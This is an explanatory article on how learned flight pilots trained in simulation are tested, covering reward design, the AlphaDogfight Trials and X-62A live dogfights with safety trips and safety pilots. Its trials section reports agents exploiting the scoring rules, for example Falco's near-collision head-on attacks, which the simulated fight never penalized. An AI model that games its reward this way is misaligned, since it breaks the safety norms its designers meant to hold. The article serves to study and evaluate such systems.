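# Testing learned pilots: how flight autonomy trained in simulation is evaluated in real aircraft

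## What is a learned pilot, and what does it mean to test one?

A learned pilot is a computer program that flies an aircraft or chooses its tactics, using behaviour learned through training rather than hand-written rules. Most of that training happens in simulators, because flight hours are expensive and a simulated crash costs nothing. Some learned pilots have since flown real aircraft, including in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme on automated dogfighting run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their programs into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in early December 2022 and flew it several times over several days in California. In 2023 DARPA began flying the same aircraft in close-range combat exercises,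 including some against an F-16 with a human pilot.

Engineers have long tested flight software by writing down what it must do, breaking that into smaller requirements, and checking that the finished code meets every one. Nobody writes such requirements for the internal workings of a learned pilot. Its developers write a goal and a scoring rule, and a training program finds the behaviour. Testers have to learn what the pilot does by watching it fly, in simulation and then in the air, and judge how far the results apply to flights it has not made.

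### Holding an altitude

Suppose a small aircraft must hold a height of 60 metres. *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for fixed-wing aircraft flying near the ground, includes this kind of task. Every hundredth of a second, the program receives an *observation* of eleven numbers, including the altitude error, the airspeed error, the pitch angle and the vertical speed. It returns an *action* of two numbers, one for the elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down) and one for the throttle. The *policy* is the function that turns the observation into the action. In a learned pilot, it is usually a neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them. Training adjusts the weights in these sums.

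Training also needs a score, the *reward*. A very plain one comes from *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a drone simulator whose simplest task is to hover at a set height:

$$r = -e - p + 0.5\,T - 100\,C$$

Here $e$ is the gap in metres between the drone's height and the target height. $T$ is 1 while the drone is at the target and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 only in a crash. The small penalty $p$ grows by 0.1 for each metre of sideways drift, and by 0.05 for each metre per second of speed and each radian (about 57 degrees) of roll or pitch. A drone that hovers level and centred but half a metre too low gets −0.5 for that step. A drone hovering exactly on target gets +0.5, and a crash subtracts 100. For their aircraft, El Hariry and colleagues replaced the straight-line penalty with a bell curve that peaks at zero altitude error. They also subtracted points for wrong airspeed, fast pitching, jerky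 controls and overshoot, and added a small bonus for every step the aircraft survived.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. The network starts with arbitrary weights and flies badly. The training algorithm compares what different actions earned, nudges the weights towards the better ones, and repeats. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe the aim as the policy $\pi$ with the greatest expected sum of discounted rewards:

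$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum runs over the whole flight, a policy that dives at the target height and shoots past it scores worse than one that eases onto it. Nobody has to write "if low, raise the nose". One training run of 150 million steps took El Hariry and colleagues under five minutes, which at a hundredth of a second per step is about 17 days of flying. Developers then usually freeze the weights, so the program that goes into the aircraft no longer learns.

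The reward ranks outcomes during training but puts no limit on what the finished network does, so it is not a specification. When El Hariry and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm, to train policies for one of their two aircraft, the policies stayed in the air in 83% of test episodes but reached and held the commanded altitude in only 50%. In about a third of the episodes, the aircraft flew safely but at the wrong altitude.

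### What an engineer can explain

The US Air Force test pilot Gregory Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, traces the conventional autopilot to 1912, when the Sperry Corporation used measurements of heading and attitude to move an aircraft's elevator and rudder. A common modern form, the PID controller, adds up three corrections: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far, and one to the rate at which the error is changing. El Hariry and colleagues used a relative of it, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), as a comparison for their learned policies. Its whole control law is

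$$u = -Kx$$

where $x$ lists the aircraft's deviations from steady flight, $u$ lists the control inputs, and $K$ is a fixed table of numbers. An engineer can point to any entry in $K$ and explain it: so much elevator for each metre of altitude error. The engineer also knows where the table came from, namely a simplified model of the aircraft near steady flight, and so knows when to distrust it.

This makes faults in the conventional law easier to diagnose, but it does not make the law perform better. On one aircraft, in a simulation with no wind, the LQR settled to within a thousandth of a millimetre of the commanded altitude. On the other it reached the altitude in only half the episodes, while policies trained with another algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), succeeded in every episode on both. El Hariry and colleagues also tested a planner that tries out random control sequences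 and scores them with a hand-written cost formula. It overshot by 41.5 metres when commanded to change altitude by at most 18 metres. They traced the error to the formula, which had no term for vertical speed, so the planner did not account for the aircraft's climb until too late. An engineer can add the missing term. A learned policy has no equivalent term to correct, so developers change the reward or the training conditions, train again, and test the new network.

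Training again from the same configuration produces a different pilot. Across three such runs of SAC, the rate of reaching the altitude averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.41. El Hariry and colleagues note that a tester who scored only one run could have ranked SAC above or below PPO. A test result therefore applies to one particular set of weights rather than to the training recipe that produced them.

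Learned pilots differ in how much of the flying they do. Search reports that those in the DARPA programme controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a human pilot does. The F-16's flight control computer still processed those inputs before they reached the control surfaces, because the airframe is unstable without it. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) limit their learned policy to choosing a heading and an airspeed about every five seconds during a simulated long-range engagement, while hand-written rules handle collision avoidance and the return to base. They argue that this keeps the system inspectable, and it certainly leaves less learned behaviour to test.

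### The vocabulary of test and approval

*Verification* means checking whether a system meets its written requirements, for instance whether the aircraft stays within one metre of the commanded altitude. *Validation* means checking whether it does what its users need, in conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange. An aircraft can pass verification but fail validation if one metre was the wrong requirement.

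*Developmental testing* takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and measure progress against the specification. The Air Force Test Center does this work for the US Air Force, which set up the center in 1951 partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft accidents, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). *Operational testing* evaluates whether the system is useful in realistic missions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires this testing to evaluate effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, for weapons, lethality.

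*Certification* is a civil authority's formal finding that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. For software, applicants usually show this by following DO-178C, an industry standard that ties code back to requirements. *Military airworthiness approval* is an armed service's equivalent finding, for its own aircraft, that a given configuration is safe to fly within stated limits. It can cover a few test flights with a human on board, and it does not mean the system is ready for combat.

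### From the simulator to service

Programmes generally begin where a failure does little harm and move towards the real aircraft and the real job. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes one such sequence, from simulated physics to a small uncrewed aircraft such as the TigerShark, then to the X-62A, then to the aircraft that will carry the system in service. DARPA's early plan was similar. Janes reported that it went from simulation to uncrewed aircraft to a full-scale aircraft. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* named an L-39 jet trainer as the full-scale aircraft, though the aircraft that flew in December 2022 was the X-62A.

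**Fast simulation** shows whether a policy can do the task at all, and from how wide a range of starting conditions. The simulator of El Hariry and colleagues runs 16,384 copies of the aircraft at once, for a total of 19.5 million steps a second. Its results are clean partly because, by default, the air is still and the policy receives the aircraft's true state instead of sensor readings. Developers can switch on disturbances or vary the physics during training (domain randomization).

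**High-fidelity simulation** can expose a policy that depends on a shortcut in the physics of the simulator it was trained in. El Hariry and colleagues compared their simulator with JSBSim, an established flight model, by letting the same aircraft fly uncontrolled in both. From a height of one metre, the two airspeed records had a correlation of 0.9999 without ground effect, the change in lift and drag close to the surface. The correlation fell to 0.948 when they switched on ground effect, because JSBSim does not model it. A policy trained in one simulator would meet different drag in the other, and testers can use the disagreement to decide where to look. The Department of Defense also recommends that testers use government-owned simulators, independent of the developer, and run the exact software that will fly.

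**Hardware-in-the-loop tests** put the real flight computer on a bench and connect it to a simulated aircraft. The simulated aircraft keeps moving while the network calculates, whereas a fast simulation can wait for it to finish, so the bench test exposes late outputs and mismatched connections. Dantas and colleagues explicitly say that their own setup, in which the policy exchanges messages with a simulator over a software link, is not hardware-in-the-loop testing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) uses the term differently, for a test that combines the dynamics of a real racing drone with depth images from a simulator.

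That racing drone flew one track more slowly in the next stage, full real flight, which its pass rate alone would not have shown. It completed its tracks every time in both the mixed tests and real flight, but its lap time on that track rose from 3.5 seconds to 4.3.

**Small aircraft** expose a policy to real air, sensors and radio links. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes flights of a small interceptor whose policy had been trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. In early flights, the link delivered data only 10 to 20 times a second. A moving target was so hard to keep in view that the team switched to virtual targets, which existed only in software. Simulation correctly predicted some behaviour, including the policy's habit of swinging the rudder back and forth. It had favoured approaches from behind the target, but in flight the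 direction of approach did not clearly matter. It is doubtful how far these findings apply to fighters. Search thinks the differences in speed and manoeuvrability would probably invalidate conclusions about high-performance aircraft drawn from drone simulations.

**A crewed test aircraft** has that speed and weight, and carries a safety pilot who can disconnect the learned pilot and take the controls. Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said in the DARPA release that the team "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results" on the first X-62A flights, but no major problems. This stage still simplifies the task. Search points out that the programs on the X-62A were given the opponent's position and motion as data, whereas an operational aircraft would have to work them out from radar and other sensors.

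**Service use** reveals failures too rare to appear in a test programme and includes tasks that nobody planned for. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to drop on moving vehicles. A human crew can judge whether a new use like this is working. For an autonomous system, it is largely up to testers to show that it works, so the department expects testing to continue after fielding.

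### What a sample of flights can tell

At each of these stages, testers see a sample of behaviour, but they want to draw a conclusion about all the conditions the aircraft may meet. Two things that normally support such a conclusion are weak or missing for a learned pilot.

One is an account of correct behaviour. Holding an altitude is easy to specify, for example as "within one metre". The Department of Defense gives a harder example, a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool", and a list of objects to avoid will never be complete. If engineers give up on the detail and keep only a top-level goal, a tester has very little to check in any particular situation. Correct behaviour is much harder to specify for a dogfight than for a robot arm.

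The other is a reason to believe that behaviour between the test points resembles behaviour at them. With $u = -Kx$ and a model of the aircraft, an engineer can calculate what happens at a speed nobody flew. A network is also a formula, and its weights can be read, but they come without an explanation. Gorton and colleagues call the rationale for its actions implicit. A tester can sometimes still reason about how a network will behave between test points. El Hariry and colleagues tested commanded altitudes of 40 and 60 metres but not 50. Their policy receives the altitude error and never the altitude, so its inputs at 50 metres would be nearly the same, and one would expect the same flying. Those tests don't support a similar guess about an aircraft that a gust has flipped upside down.

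Even a large number of trials can cover the possible flight conditions only sparsely. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a partly learned controller, each starting from random values of six quantities, including airspeed, angle of attack and rates of rotation. That is only a little denser than a grid with three values of each quantity, which takes $3^6 = 729$ points. The paper calls the trials an empirical check over the tested range, not a formal analysis covering errors in the aerodynamic model or outside disturbances. Adding weather, terrain, other aircraft and an enemy brings the number of possible combinations into the billions to trillions, according to the Department of Defense.

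Enemy behavior is especially hard to sample because the enemy chooses the conditions. Dantas and colleagues trained their policy against opponents that followed fixed rules, and they warn that it may have overfitted to a predictable adversary. More wins against the same opponents would not show whether the policy had overfitted. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, as issued in December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature.

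## What did the simulated dogfights of 2019 and 2020 show?

DARPA held a competition in simulation, the AlphaDogfight Trials, from September 2019 to August 2020, before the ACE programme put a learned pilot into a real fighter. Eight teams each built a program, or *agent*, to fly a simulated F-16 in a close-range gun fight against one opponent. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the teams ranged from Lockheed Martin to a firm of four people. The teams also included Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won with an agent called Falco, which then beat a human F-16 pilot in all five fights. The significance of that score depends heavily on the rules of the fight.

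### The rules of the fight

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework built on the JSBSim flight model, which ran faster than real time and so suited training by trial and error. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), which covers Lockheed Martin's entry, reports that an agent could read the state of the fight and set its aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. The state included the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and rates of rotation, with no sensor noise.

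The gun had no trigger and no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the line of its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. Closer than 500 feet, the gun did nothing. An aircraft lost when damage used up its health or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the *hard deck*. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

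### Graded opponents and ratings

APL also built a series of increasingly difficult opponents. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. "Rosie" made small, timed changes of height and speed. "BUD FSM" recognised the state of the fight and picked a scripted response. A scripted opponent could, for example, brake hard when an attacker closed in from behind, so that the attacker shot past. APL trained the most advanced opponent, "AlphaMav0", by *self-play*. The newest version fought frozen earlier versions of itself, and once it won often enough, the software added a copy of it to the pool of opponents and training continued. Stronger versions came up as opponents more often, but the mixture kept the newest version from specialising against a single rival.

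To compare versions, APL used Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo invented for chess. The scheme treats an agent's performance in one game as a random draw from a bell curve centred on its rating, with the higher draw winning. The chance that A beats B is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R_A - R_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings, $\sigma$ is the spread of the curve and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the spread of 200 points traditional in chess, a 200-point lead predicts a win about 76% of the time.

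An Elo rating only measures an agent relative to the pool it has played. It also gives each agent a single number, which implies that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Dogfighting agents don't always fit a single ranking. Pope and colleagues played 13 versions of their agent 100 times each against several in-house opponents. Ranked by wins minus losses, version 10 tied for fifth against an opponent called the aggressive shooter but came eleventh against one called the conservative shooter.

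APL gave the teams its own agents to practise against in advance, so a high score against them partly reflected that practice. These agents were the only opponents in the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020. When the pandemic delayed the final, the organisers added a remote scrimmage in May in which the teams' agents fought one another. The final, on 18–20 August, began with a day against APL's agents, followed by a day of round-robin matches between the teams. The top four teams advanced to a knockout, and the champion fought the human pilot.

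The agents improved quickly between events. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, they struggled just to fly the aircraft in the first trial. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who then managed ACE, said that by the second, pilots thought the agents' flying looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres.

### How the agents trained

The simulator scored agents by the damage they dealt. An untrained agent almost never deals any, because it must first point its nose within a degree of another moving aircraft. Developers often address this with *reward shaping*, which uses expert knowledge to add intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards the rare success.

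Lockheed Martin's agent shows how much these extra terms decide. It consisted of three policies, each trained separately with soft actor-critic for up to a month, and a fourth network that chose among them ten times a second. The first policy aimed for the *control zone*, the area behind an opponent from which the opponent can't shake off a pursuer. One term in its reward was

$$r = (\bar\theta - 2)\,S(\bar\phi) - \bar\theta + 1$$

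$\bar\theta$ is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, and $\bar\phi$ is the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, both scaled so that 1 means 180 degrees. $S$ is a smooth switch, near 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and near 1 when it is in front. The term is +1 when the agent points at its opponent from directly behind ($\bar\theta = 0$, $S = 0$) and −1 when the opponent is on the agent's tail ($\bar\theta = 1$, $S = 1$). It is also −1 in a nose-to-nose pass ($\bar\theta = 0$, $S = 1$), so this term penalized a head-on attack as much as being chased.

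For the other two policies, called "shooters", Pope and colleagues replaced this term with one that depended only on where the agent's own nose pointed. Those policies learned to attack from every side, including head on.

Shaping also had side effects. To give the shooters more practice with the gun, the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten during their training. Pope and colleagues suspect that this taught the agent to prefer a good position for the next pass over immediate damage, which helps when a fight takes many hits but hurts when a few are enough. In the final against Falco, their agent got its gun on target 7% more often but from farther away, and it tended to break off inside 800 feet while Falco kept closing in. The agent also could not observe its opponent's health, so it lost fights it had nearly won. It had trained against thirty different opponents as well as itself,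 and apparently none of them had punished the habit enough to remove it. DeMay and colleagues warn about such side effects and preferred to train their own agents on a curriculum of easier tasks leading up to the full fight.

The team also found that a test result depends on the computer as well as on the network's weights. The same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. These differences recurred fifty times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. To remedy this, the team cut off the inputs after six decimal places and the commands after two.

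Heron disclosed less. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president Brett Darcey said the company started with soft actor-critic and switched to proximal policy optimization in early 2020, after its progress stalled. It trained Falco against a league of other agents, 102 of them by Aviation Week's count, with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. The reward was simple and based mostly on the angle and distance to the target. Darcey told Janes that Heron used reinforcement learning for everything from handling the aircraft to tactics, while some rivals relied on expert rules or mixed designs.

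Falco learned to attack head on without anyone at Heron telling it to. According to Darcey, the league's agents became so good at conventional manoeuvring that fights between them ended in draws, and the ones that rose to the top had found another way to win. Falco also changed its commands only about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to use the full fifty. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said the slower rate made its flying smoother and its aim steadier.

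### Four billion steps

Falco trained for four billion simulation steps, which accounts of the trials often misreport as billions of practice dogfights. Darcey told Overt Defense that the steps were units of time, he thought 100 milliseconds each, and that the submitted agent had 31 years of flight training.

Steps of that length don't quite match the 31 years either, since four billion of them add up to 12.7 years. Perhaps the count covered only part of the training (Aviation Week's wording is "at least 4 billion training examples"), or perhaps Darcey misremembered the length of a step. If the fights averaged a minute, 31 years would be about 16 million fights, far more than any human pilot will ever fly.

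### The final day

Each knockout match had 20 fights from neutral starting positions. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2. Heron then won the final against Lockheed Martin, 16 to 4.

The human pilot, known only by the call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Falco usually won on the first pass or soon after. Banger lasted longer in each successive fight, and in the fifth he descended towards the hard deck. This was a good tactic because Heron's agents in earlier trials had flown into the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, Bell told Aviation Week. Heron had worked on that fault before the final, and Falco stayed above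 the hard deck and won. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that Banger never got off a shot.

### Head-on attacks and the training rules

Falco usually opened by turning straight at its opponent, firing, and pulling away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots are trained not to do this. Air Force crews must follow the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) when they train. Javorsek told Aviation Week that the rules prohibit aircraft from passing within 500 feet of each other and pilots from taking gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, limits that he said both sides "were violating routinely".

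U.S. Navy training rules are much the same. They forbid gun attacks within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose (the same 135 degrees when measured from the tail) because of the risk of collision. They also set a minimum gun range of 1,000 feet. In the trials, the gun did the most damage between 500 and 1,000 feet, so the scoring most rewarded shots that Navy pilots may not take in training. A near-collision carried no penalty, since only the gun and the hard deck could reduce an aircraft's health.

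These are safety rules for practice, and they do not make the tactic illegitimate in war. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* observes that a pilot in a real fight has to consider what the adversary can do, such as shoot forward during a head-on pass. Banger said that an autonomous aircraft taking such a shot at an enemy would be welcome. But a jet that destroys its opponent at that distance may fly into the wreckage, and the simulated fight did not penalize that risk.

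So the match compared an agent trained for these rules with a pilot whose habits came from different rules. Banger acknowledged this, admitting to being uncomfortable flying where a collision was possible. The difference in training does not explain the whole result, because according to Darcey, Falco could still use conventional manoeuvring to get behind opponents who refused the head-on pass.

### Exact information and a virtual cockpit

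Falco's aim also depended on knowing exactly where its opponent was. At 1,000 feet, one degree is about 17 feet to the side, so a 20-foot error in the reported position could have made Falco miss even if it aimed perfectly at that position. Real sensor readings contain errors, and nobody tested how quickly those errors would reduce Falco's advantage. Darcey readily agreed that the agent had a great advantage over the human.

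APL tried to give the pilot equivalent information. The virtual-reality headset showed range, closing speed and relative height, and an icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view. Even so, a person cannot read a display as fast as a program reads numbers. The set-up helped Banger in one respect, because a pilot in a chair does not feel the strong forces of hard turns. Falco kept within the simulated F-16's limits on those forces, but they could not tire it as they would a pilot in a real aircraft.

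### What five wins out of five can support

Suppose Falco had the same chance $p$ of winning each fight against Banger, and that one fight did not affect the next. The chance of five straight wins is $p^5$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on the true win rate:

$$p^5 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$$

An agent that wins only 55% of its fights will still win all five fights in a set about one time in twenty. An agent that wins 60% has about the same chance of matching or beating Heron's record of 16 wins in 20 fights against Lockheed Martin. That record is slightly stronger evidence of a win rate above one half than a 5–0 sweep, because it comes from four times as many fights. Putting a useful bound on the rate of a rare failure, such as a collision, takes far more than 20 fights.

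The bound also applies only to this pilot, this simulator and these rules. Even so, the chance of winning probably changed during the trial, because Banger was learning between fights while the rules kept the agents fixed.

A rematch in early 2021 slightly supports this. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) reports that a flight-simulator player called Sungho lost the first several fights against Falco but won one of the five. Heron attributed his win to the human ability to adapt and learn on the spot, which its agent lacked. With four wins in five, the lower bound on Falco's win rate drops to about 34%.

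The human match was also a poor way to rank agents. Like Falco, Lockheed Martin's entry beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0, but it lost to Falco 16–4.

### What the organisers claimed

DARPA's stated aims for the trials were to reduce risk for ACE by finding out cheaply whether a program could learn close-range air combat before anyone paid for flights, to attract companies outside the usual defence contractors, and to test whether a competition could speed development. DeMay and colleagues conclude that the trials met all three aims. The evidence for the first is good, since most teams' agents went from barely flying to manoeuvring competently in under a year. Their abstract also claims that agents could surpass human experts, but this needs the qualification they add later in the article, that the agents had unrealistic advantages such as perfect information.

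Javorsek said the goal was to earn the respect of a fighter pilot, and eventually of fighter pilots generally. Convincing even a couple of them would have counted as success. Banger, at least, said it would show a lack of integrity to walk away distrusting the agent's fine control and its ability to score kills. Justin Mock, who commented on the final for DARPA, said in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) that the trials were not definitive, but that "in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works".

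The agency's acting deputy director, David Honey, was less cautious. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he said in a speech opening the competition that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Javorsek thought that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet. Heron planned to use a cheap drone next, with a wingspan of two or three feet, chosen, Darcey said, "because we are going to crash them".

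## How have learned pilots been tested in real fighters?

After the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA planned to fly the agents in small aircraft that developers could risk crashing. It skipped that phase and flew them in a full-sized F-16 with people on board. Hefron said in the DARPA release on those first flights that this saved a year or more. DARPA could skip the phase because the F-16 was the X-62A VISTA, whose crew can let an untrusted program fly and get control back automatically if the program goes wrong. Because of that protection, a clean record on the X-62A is weaker evidence about the learned pilots than it first appears.

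### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

The X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) is a two-seat F-16 that has flown since the 1990s and belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A second system can take over the jet's control surfaces, calculate how another aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick movements, and move the surfaces so that the X-62A responds the same way. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gives the MQ-20, a jet-powered drone, as an example of an aircraft the X-62A can imitate. For the first learned pilots, it imitated a standard F-16, the aircraft they had trained on.

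The simulation software runs alongside the F-16's original flight control computer and does not replace it, according to *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* by Calspan, a company that helps the school operate the aircraft. The aircraft can therefore always go back to flying as an ordinary F-16.

An aircraft that flies on calculated commands can take them from a program as easily as from a pilot's stick. To support this, an upgrade completed in 2022 added three software suites and much more computing power, Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. One of the suites, the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation, lets a program control the simulated aircraft instead of the pilot. It runs on a mission computer nicknamed the "Einstein Box", according to I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of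 Air Power*.

The weapons in these dogfights existed only in software. Johns Hopkins APL, which had run the AlphaDogfight Trials, wrote a program called the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM) to simulate them, apply the training rules and pass information between the agent, the aircraft, the pilots and the engineers on the ground. Every developer's agent connected to the X-62A through ADOM, and Mike Avera of APL said the agents could not fly the aircraft without it.

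### Safety trips and safety pilots

The aircraft's automatic protection is a system of *safety trips* that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Engineers showed that the system worked in the late 1990s, long before anyone wanted to load a neural network onto the aircraft, and the 2022 upgrade did not change it.

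Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test on this aircraft in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. They explain that the limits confine an experiment to a smaller range of flight than a normal F-16 can manage, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. As a made-up example, if the airframe can stand 9 g and a trip fires at 7 g, the trip disconnects a controller that keeps pulling before it can damage the aircraft. After the trip, the aircraft handles like an ordinary F-16 again.

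Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in the ACE programme. He told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting, because "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He also said that every test flight had counted as "low risk", which in flight testing meant no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. Gray called the learned pilots "completely unproven robots", but the rating applied to the whole arrangement, so a flight would still be low risk however badly the learned pilot flew within the limits.

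The X-62A's protection is probably weakest against hitting another aircraft. Limits on speed, attitude and load protect the jet from its own manoeuvres, but it can fly into its opponent while staying well within them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an earlier project, Have Raider, that used VISTA to test automatic formation flying. The aircraft carried an automatic collision-avoidance system, but it only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was mainly responsible for avoiding a collision. For the live dogfights, two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the learned pilot with their own switch.

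### Changing the pilot between fights

Engineers normally have to recheck conventional flight software after changing it, because flight safety depends on the software being correct. On the X-62A, it depended on the safety trips and the people, which stayed the same when a developer loaded a new network. An official with AFRL's own air-combat programme said the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues.

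In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, described even faster changes. Engineers uploaded software while the jet waited to enter the runway, and the crew switched between versions of the same agent in the air between fights. Switching in the air also allows a fairer comparison, because both versions fly on the same aircraft, on the same day and in much the same air.

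Over the programme's 21 flights to September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The figure shows how fast the team worked, but not how much of the learned behaviour changed. A network's behaviour is in its weights, which are not lines of code, and APL's list of what changed from test to test includes control laws, network constraints and the aircraft's own software as well as the agents.

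Other parts of the programme were slow. Search reports that each team needed months to learn the software before it could train and evaluate anything, and that preparing the flights took detailed planning among dozens of organisations. A team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology flew a new type of network six months after joining, which was fast by ACE's standards. Developers could replace the learned pilot in an afternoon, but they had to work with a set of observations, actions and tasks that they could not easily change.

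### From imaginary opponents to a crewed F-16

The first learned pilots flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE shared the flights with AFRL's programme, whose agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. The ACE agents, developed by EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, fought close-range battles against other computer programs. Because there was no opposing aircraft in the air, a bad decision could lose a simulated fight but could not cause a collision with the opponent. The agents still had to stay within the real airspace boundaries. They flew for more than 17 hours in all, according to I-Connect007.

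The next tests followed what test pilots call a *build-up approach*, in which they fly the least dangerous test points first and move to harder ones only when the results match their predictions. In September 2023, the X-62A began flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot. It defended first, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes.

Kohler reports that the team used this order to build up safety. It probably helped because it gave the learned pilot control of the spacing gradually. When the learned pilot defends, the human is behind it, can see it, and can break off if it does something strange. When the learned pilot attacks, it decides how fast to close in. In a head-on pass, each pilot depends on the other, and neither has much time to react.

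Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, gave the numbers for those passes in a video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*: "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". This is best read as the closing speed of two jets each doing about 600 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* has the aircraft flying at Mach 2, which is probably a misunderstanding of the same figure. At 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft approach each other by 1,760 feet every second, so if they were pointing straight at each other at 2,000 feet, they would meet in

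$$\frac{2000}{1760} \approx 1.1 \text{ seconds}$$

That is close, but still 20 times the distance at which Falco sometimes passed its opponents in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The live programme had added safety rules that the simulated fights lacked. According to the Department of Defense update quoted by DefenseScoop, the team trained and tested its agents to avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft, obey combat training rules, and fire only where the line of fire was clear. Hefron also told reporters that the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Developers added those rules before the live fights.

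Valpiani defined trust in the programme as compliance with these norms. He accepted that the agents would fly differently from humans, as long as they achieved the aims of a fight and followed the rules. Testers can check compliance, but this definition is narrower than what most people mean by trusting a pilot, because a dogfight can go badly even when the pilot breaks no rule.

### What the unused switch shows

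The safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights, according to Kohler. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video's claim that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

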